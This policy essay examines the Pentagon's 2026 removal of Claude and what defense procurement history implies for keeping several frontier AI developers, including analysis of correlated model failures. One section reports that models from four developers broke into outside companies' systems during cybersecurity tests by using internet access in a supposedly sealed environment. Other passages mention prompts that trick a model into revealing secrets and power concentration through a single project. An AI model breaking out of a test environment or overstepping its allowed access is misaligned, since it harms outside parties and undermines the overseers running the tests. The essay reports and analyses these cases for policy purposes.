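The Pentagon took longer to remove Claude than it was supposed to take to approve a replacement. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as substitutes, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10, after the deadline had passed, Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. On October 5, 220 days after Hegseth's announcement and about five weeks after the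 deadline, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

The Pentagon did not explain the delay, but the war with Iran probably contributed to it. The war began on February 28, the day after Hegseth's announcement. The Pentagon relied on Claude for seven months of the war, although it had officially called the product a threat to national security. La Nación's *Es oficial* reports that people familiar with the work told the BBC the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran in the week before the October statement.

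Accounts of Maven's move away from Claude differ. Michael said in September that all of Maven's work had moved to other models months earlier. The BBC's sources described Claude as part of Maven. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University and former defense official, said this had made Claude hard to remove quickly. Palantir may have moved the main functions first and some smaller ones last.

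It is also unclear whether the Pentagon has stopped using Claude altogether. A spokesperson told MeriTalk that the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). When CNBC asked Michael on November 20 whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he gave a narrower answer: "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities" (reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). One possible exception is Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it in April, and Michael has described Mythos as a separate national security matter.

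Seven months is still very fast compared with weapons procurement. Operational Air Force units received General Electric's alternative fighter engine seven years after the service's first contract for it. But General Electric had to develop that engine, while OpenAI, Google and xAI had already built their models for other customers, and the Pentagon had to approve and connect them.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the cost of the switch, some of which its contractors paid. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had to re-engineer products they sold to the government and did not know which rules applied to anything they had used Claude to help make.

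### Whether the replacements are as good

Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters in the spring that they were reluctant to give up Claude because they considered it better than the alternatives. Michael said in September that the change had "been great". He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

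Both could be right, since Reuters spoke to its sources months earlier and OpenAI had released newer models by September. Michael's comparison may also have been unfair to Claude. The Pentagon had little reason to approve new versions of a model it was removing, so users were probably comparing a recent ChatGPT with an older Claude. Michael is also not a neutral judge, because he wrote the memorandum that the Pentagon used to justify designating Anthropic a risk.

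One official told Vincent that he could use Claude at home to do in 20 minutes what took him four hours on government systems. He blamed GenAI.mil's limits, because he could not build agents there or connect the portal to his email. ChatGPT or Gemini might have been just as fast without those limits, so his account is weak evidence about the models themselves.

None of these accounts measures the models' performance. The Pentagon tests models on tasks that resemble its own, so it could compare the error rates of Claude and its replacements on the same tasks. If it has, it has not published the results. People outside the government can therefore tell how long the switch took, but not how much quality the military lost or gained.

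### Punishing a supplier for its terms

A buyer that wants several suppliers has reason to be careful about how it treats the ones it rejects, because other companies may see that treatment and decide that government work is not worth the risk. The trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the Pentagon could now designate a logistics company that refuses to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association, objects that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

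So far, developers have remained willing to supply the Pentagon. At least seven companies signed agreements within about two months of the designation, including some that were new to classified work. They may have seen an opportunity in Anthropic's removal. A company deciding in 2028 whether to build a military version of its model might be more cautious, and if some companies never apply, nobody will be able to count them.

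The Pentagon might also have been able to keep Anthropic without letting a supplier set conditions on how it uses AI. TechSpot reports that several of the companies that signed in May said their technology would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon answered that such uses would be illegal and that companies should trust its oversight. If these uses are illegal, the practical difference from Anthropic's terms may be small, even though the Pentagon could accept the limits only as a description of the law and not as a supplier's condition.

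In November, Michael said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that a company whose product weapons makers cannot use does not belong in the Pentagon's supply chain. This is a wider disagreement than the one described in Lin's order, where the negotiations came down to two restrictions, neither of which was a general ban on weapons work. If Anthropic's terms are as broad as Michael says, the Pentagon had a much better reason to choose other suppliers, but that would still not explain why it tried to stop its contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work.

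The Pentagon's direct purchases gave it little power over Anthropic. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its Pentagon contract had a ceiling of $200 million, about 0.25% of that amount. The bans on other customers were the larger threat, and Anthropic told the court that they could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

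The Pentagon could still regain Anthropic as a supplier because the company has so many other customers. A missile maker that lost its military orders would probably close the production line and lay off its engineers, but Anthropic continues to train new versions of Claude for its other customers. Amodei met Trump twice at the White House around the end of September. If the two sides settled their dispute, the Pentagon could test a current version of Claude and start using it again, perhaps within a few months.

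## What the defense record implies for keeping several frontier AI developers

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic, and could perhaps take it back, because other customers pay for the development of Claude. Few weapons makers have other customers to pay for development, so the history of missile and engine suppliers is a limited guide for a government that wants several frontier AI developers to exist.

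Some writers on AI already draw on that history. In a June 2026 commentary for Federal News Network, the technology policy analyst Roslyn Layton praised the Pentagon for turning to several AI companies after decades of dependence on a few prime contractors. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces the Pentagon's dependence on AI companies to the outsourcing of weapons development and the mergers after the Cold War. It says that competition dwindled and costs failed to fall. Carril and Duggan's study of the mergers supports the claim about competition, but its evidence on prices was too weak to settle the claim about costs.

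These authors use the defense industry as a general warning about dependence. More specific comparisons, such as likening a licensed AI model to a missile built from another company's drawings, are inferences from the procurement record and deserve less confidence than the results measured in that record.

### Training costs and the learning curve

A second missile maker is expensive mainly because splitting an order slows each company's progress down the learning curve. An AI developer spends a large sum to train a model but can then copy it at almost no cost, so the cost of serving customers is mostly computing. A second developer has to pay for its own training, but dividing customers between two developers raises the cost of serving each customer only slightly.

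Suppose that training a frontier model costs $10 billion. The table shows how much a second developer adds to the total cost as people use AI more.

| Cost of running models for all customers | Total with one developer | Total with two developers | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion | 50% |
| $40 billion | $50 billion | $60 billion | 20% |
| $90 billion | $100 billion | $110 billion | 10% |

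A growing market therefore makes a second AI developer relatively cheaper, while a larger missile order does not reduce the percentage lost to the learning curve. The example is too favorable to a second AI developer, however, because the $10 billion recurs with every generation of models, while a fighter engine can stay in production for decades. AI developers also learn from practice, particularly how to train the next model.

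*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, gives a rule of thumb for when a second developer will enter the market for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

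The rule holds only if competition leaves total revenue unchanged. Suppose customers would pay a single developer $30 billion more than it costs to run the models. Two developers splitting that equally would get $15 billion each, enough to cover training costs of $10 billion each. But if competition cut prices until only $18 billion was left, each would get $9 billion and one would eventually leave. Forethought accepts that training costs will reduce the number of projects, but doubts that they will reduce it to one. Antitrust law discourages monopolies, and competition may produce enough innovation to justify the duplicated expense.

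If training became so expensive that only one company could recover the cost, a government that wanted a second developer would have to fund one, as the US government funded the F-35's alternative engine until 2011. A government could also end up having to fund a second developer if it barred anyone else from buying the most capable models. Developers would then have a single customer, as fighter makers do, and much less reason to risk their own money.

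### A small customer

The four Pentagon contracts of July 2025 had ceilings of $200 million each. Anthropic told a court that the government's bans could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That potential one-year loss was at least ten times the most it could have earned from its contract. Lockheed Martin, by contrast, gets about 70 percent of its revenue from the US government.

The Pentagon's position in AI is closer to its position in chips in the late 1970s, when commercial computer makers, not the military, had the buying power to demand a second source. The Pentagon could not expect OpenAI to license its best model to Google in return for a $200 million contract. It also doesn't have to pay to keep either company in business.

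A small customer has less protection if suppliers merge. The Pentagon's buying power probably held down weapons prices after the mergers of the 1990s, but an AI developer that earns nearly all its money elsewhere risks little by overcharging the Pentagon. The Pentagon therefore depends on commercial customers having a choice of developers, so ordinary merger control matters more for AI than it did for missiles.

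The government still has powers that a small customer lacks. Its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk threatened the company's business with other customers. Such a threat can punish a developer but is a poor way to encourage new ones.

### Price, capacity and continuity

Competition for commercial customers already limits what the Pentagon pays for AI, so the Pentagon does not need to split its purchases each year and guarantee the losing bidder a share. It does have to pay to clear each model for classified networks, test it and connect it to other software. Layton argues that using several companies gives the Pentagon negotiating power, though she accepts that it makes integration harder. That negotiating power depends on having another model ready to use, so a rival that analysts already use for part of their work gives the Pentagon more of it than one that has yet to pass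 its security reviews.

The defense record is less helpful on capacity. A second missile plant adds output because it has its own machines and workers, but a second AI developer adds output only if it brings more computers. Otherwise, the government could run more copies of the first developer's model on the same machines. Two developers that rent from the same cloud company would also both run short of computing power if that company did. Rocket motor makers had a similar weakness when they all bought ammonium perchlorate from one plant. A government worried about wartime demand for AI should therefore look first at chips, data centers and electricity.

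The strongest argument for keeping several developers is continuity, because another may be able to take over if one goes bankrupt, falls behind or refuses the government's terms. The Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude after about seven months, whereas a new missile maker might need years to take over. But in late October Toh and Mullins wrote that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, and that it was unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement. The government can also depend on the system that connects the models to its data. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, which public money helped to develop, and licenses it to the military. Having three language models inside Maven would not help if the military lost access to Maven.

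Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee AI infrastructure, especially the systems that hold its data. They accept that this would cost more at first. Weapons programs offer some evidence that a capable buyer matters as much as a second supplier. Camm credited the success of the F-16's two engines partly to an experienced Air Force engine office.

### Licensing a model to a second company

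A government that cared mainly about continuity could have a developer license a model's weights to another company. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. With the weights, the right software and enough computers, the second company could keep running the model if the developer closed or refused to sell. This should be easier than moving a chip design to another factory was in the 1970s, when the second manufacturer also had to learn the first one's manufacturing process.

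But the second company would be supplying a licensed copy of the same model. A prompt that tricks one copy into revealing secret information would probably work on the other, and if one misreads a certain kind of radar image, the other will too. Using one copy to check the other would therefore add little. The second company's copy would also become outdated, because the company could not train a successor without the developer's data and methods. AMD had a similar problem when it could make Intel's older processors but had no settled right to the 386.

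The Pentagon already has part of this protection. Anthropic could not change or shut down a version of Claude after delivering it, so the immediate danger in a dispute was losing access to newer versions.

Every additional holder of the weights is another place from which someone could steal them. Developers of open-weight models give up secrecy by publishing the weights, so any capable cloud company can act as a second source. Layton favors such models because officials can test them for bias and for compliance with rules of engagement. Having the weights makes independent testing easier, but it does not show officials why a model gave a particular answer.

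Forethought suggests weight-sharing for a different purpose, to limit the leading AGI project's advantage. The leader would have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model, where "effective" accounts for improvements in training methods. This resembles directed licensing, except that the licensees would get an older product and would normally have models of their own. It could also make the field less diverse, since a competitor that built its next model on the leader's weights might inherit their faults.

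### The arithmetic of shared faults

Protection against a design fault depends on how often two systems fail together. Suppose each fails at a task with probability p. The correlation r between their failures is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. Counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0, each system has a variance of p(1 − p), so

r = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

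Rearranging this gives

P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

The probability that at least one fails is 2p minus this amount. The table uses a failure rate of 5 percent for each system.

| Correlation | Both fail | If one fails, the chance that the other does too | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 9.75% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 14.5% | 9.28% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 5% |

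An independent backup reduces the chance of total failure from 5 percent to 0.25 percent. If the two suppliers' failures have a correlation of 0.5, the backup reduces that chance only by about half.

Even a small correlation between failures makes reliable systems much more likely to fail together. If two systems each fail once in a thousand uses and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million uses. With a correlation of 0.1, both fail about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often. A planner who simply multiplies the two failure rates may therefore greatly underestimate the risk that both systems fail.

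Whether a second system helps depends on the kind of failure. If one model becomes unavailable and another can do its work, the government is left without a working model only when both fail. But if the failure is a model breaking into a hospital's computers, one is enough to do harm. If each model has a 5 percent chance of failing this way, running two independent models raises the risk to 9.75 percent, and running four raises it to about 18.5 percent. Correlation between the models lowers the chance of an accident here, because the failures tend to happen together.

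A military can also give each system to half of its units, as the Air Force divided its F-16s between two engines. On average, 5 percent of units would still lose their system, however correlated the failures were. Compared with using a single system, it would be more common for some units to lose theirs, but less common for all units to lose theirs at once. A commander would usually accept that, because half a fleet can still fight.

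### Separately written programs

Software engineers have long hoped that versions of the same program written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, a computer runs several versions at once and accepts the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently, using a missile defense problem in which each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor.

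Twenty-seven students at two American universities wrote programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss them. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran them all on another million. Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would imply if the failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

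In one extreme pair, a program from California failed all 323 tests that a program from Virginia failed. If their failures had been independent, they would probably have shared none. The correlation between their failures works out to nearly 0.6, although many other pairs had no failures in common.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one student overlooked one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make the same mistakes there. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them correct. They also warned that their result came from small programs for one problem, and they did not conclude that separate versions were useless.

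Some systems only need to detect disagreement between programs. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway signals that turned red when two programs gave different results. This check catches any fault that the two programs do not share, but it requires a safe default, which a military may not have when deciding whether an approaching object is a missile.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They got 48 usable programs, written with five coding tools and models from several developers. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometrical error, calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that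 contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program failed 10,469 tests, more than half of all the failures, so much of the improvement probably came from outvoting it. No group of three failed more than 419. Voting barely helped at the 95th percentile of failures, where a single program failed 429 tests and a group failed 419, because it removed unusual mistakes but not the common one.

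### Whether another developer's model makes different mistakes

A government that buys models from two developers hopes the models will make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among the three wrong answers. Part of that agreement may arise simply because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as models.

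Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies. On a second set of 349 models, the difference was nearly seven points. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A buyer who assumed the two designs were independent because the sellers were different would have been mistaken.

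Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If that continues, the best models will be the least useful as backups for one another. But in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and found that the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The two studies used different measures and different tasks. Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong answers, whereas a program can go wrong in many ways. It is therefore unclear whether progress in AI makes independent developers more or less useful as backups for each other.

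Both studies found far more shared failures than would occur if failures were independent. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, a vote among three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure was only 27 percent. Using different models was clearly better, but rewording the request for the program made little difference. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a program had to handle, where a backup would be most valuable.

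A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the best single model answered 90.5 percent of its questions correctly, while a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3 percent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time, but the others outvoted it too often. Several models would be more useful to a government that knew which one to trust for each kind of work, and it would need to run its own tests to learn that.

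The overlap also appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models came from three of the four developers that received Pentagon contracts in 2025, although GPT-4o is now old. An intelligence analyst who asked all three about the chance of a coup would learn little more than by asking one.

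These results make a correlation of zero very unlikely, but none gives the r a military planner would need. The forecasting study measured the size of errors rather than whether a system failed, and Kim and colleagues measured how often models agreed when both were wrong. A planner needs to know how often two current models fail seriously on the same military task. The Pentagon could measure this with its own test questions, but it does not appear to have published any such figures.

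### One evaluator and four developers

Developers can also share a fault without having similar models. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. All four developers had used the same outside evaluator, an Israeli company called Irregular. Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the developers' disclosures all referred to one underlying issue in a single test scenario. The failures had at first looked separate because the developers announced them at different times over seven weeks.

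The evaluator, Irregular, tested all four developers' models in an environment that should have been sealed off but had internet access, and all of them used that access. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that this error makes the case about managing a supplier rather than about four developers losing control of their models. That is only partly right, because Irregular's chief executive said the models had made the error worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*.

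These developers shared Irregular as an evaluator, a little as both of the military's main rocket families once shared the RL10 engine. A government that wants independent suppliers has to consider who tests their models as well as who builds them. A shared evaluator can compare models and warn every developer when it finds a problem, so the government need not forbid one, but somebody else should do some of the testing.

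The government could create a shared fault by giving every developer the same safety test. If the test misses a weakness, all of their models may pass with it. General Electric's fighter engine avoided the F100's wear problem partly because the Air Force had set a different requirement for it. Two sets of tests, written by separate teams, might provide some of the same benefit for AI at a small fraction of the cost of another developer.

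### One project or several

Some plans for governing AI would merge the Western efforts to build AGI into one project. In Forethought's 2024 note, Hadshar and Davidson examine how that would affect racing between developers, the security of the models and the concentration of power. They mention defense contracting only briefly, as one way for a government to be closely involved without running a single project, and do not use the history of second sources as evidence.

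The main argument for a single project is that companies competing to be first may neglect safety. With no Western rivals, a project could spend more time on testing. Hadshar and Davidson reply that regulation could also restrain a race, and that competition sometimes improves safety, for example when companies examine each other's systems or try to look more responsible.

Merging Western developers into a single project could help or hurt the West in its competition with China. Combining their computers might increase the West's lead and give it time to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a government that had created a national project to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause. Bureaucracy and lost innovation could also slow a single project, a delay that people who want more time for safety research might welcome but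 those most worried about China would not.

The defense record offers little evidence about this kind of race, because a missile maker in a split buy could not decide on its own to develop a far more dangerous missile and sell it to the public. The closest case is Livermore, the second weapons laboratory, which the government opened partly because officials expected a second design team to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb.

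A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could draw on more government help, but it would also be a more valuable target. As a rough comparison, if each of two developers has an independent 5 percent chance of losing its weights to thieves, there is a 9.75 percent chance that at least one will. A merged project would be less likely to suffer a theft as long as its own chance stayed below 9.75 percent, which it could do even if it attracted considerably more attacks than either developer. But a thief who succeeded would probably get a more advanced model. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could provide or require strong security at several companies, which would weaken the case for merging them.

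Their main reason for opposing a merger is that it would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any one of several competing developers, and fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best models to everyone else, and it would probably be closer to the government. At worst, a small group might use it to seize permanent control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a more extreme possibility, in which very rapid AI progress turns the first successful project into a de facto world government.

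A single project could have rules that limit its power, such as a duty to sell access to its models. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would be as reliable as competition, because officials could abandon a rule more easily than a company could ignore its rivals. The FTC's order on Northrop Grumman's rocket motor business, a modest example from defense, did not keep Boeing in the next large missile contest.

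Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would probably be harmful overall, but they call this a very uncertain best guess. Their conclusion depends partly on their view that the danger from AI with the wrong goals is less than 10 percent, lower than many others believe. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater could accept their account of power and still prefer one project.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether other developers could contain a failure. If one company builds a dangerous system and its competitors' systems can detect and stop it, having several developers provides protection, and the risk to reduce is that all of them fail. If nobody can stop it, each additional developer adds to the chance of disaster. The procurement record cannot settle this, because a faulty engine affects only the aircraft it powers, and the other company's engine never has to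 stop it.

### Counting owners and designs separately

Hadshar and Davidson also describe a middle course, intended to limit the power of a central project, in which the project does only the initial training and safety testing. It would then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would give buyers price competition and some continuity, but every seller's product would start from the same design, so a fault introduced in the initial training could affect all of them.

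An international project would have a similar weakness. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how governments might develop AGI together, though Forethought does not plan to continue most of that work. The governments might prevent one another from misusing the project, but they would share its technical faults unless it kept more than one design.

The number of owners and the number of designs can differ, as with ULA's two rockets or the government's two weapons laboratories. The table applies this distinction to AI.

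| Arrangement | Continuity if an organization fails | Protection against a design fault | Limit on one owner's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project with one design | None | None | Only through rules |
| One central model that several companies adapt and sell | Partial, if the companies hold the weights | Little | Some, while the project keeps sharing |
| One owner with two separate design teams | Partial | Partial | Only through rules |
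| Several independent developers | Good | Partial | Strongest |

A government that chose a single project could therefore still pay for two design teams, with separate training data, methods and evaluators, and have each team examine the other's models. Sharing data or testers would save money every year, but the government would have to resist doing so, because the loss of independence might go unnoticed until both models failed at the same task.
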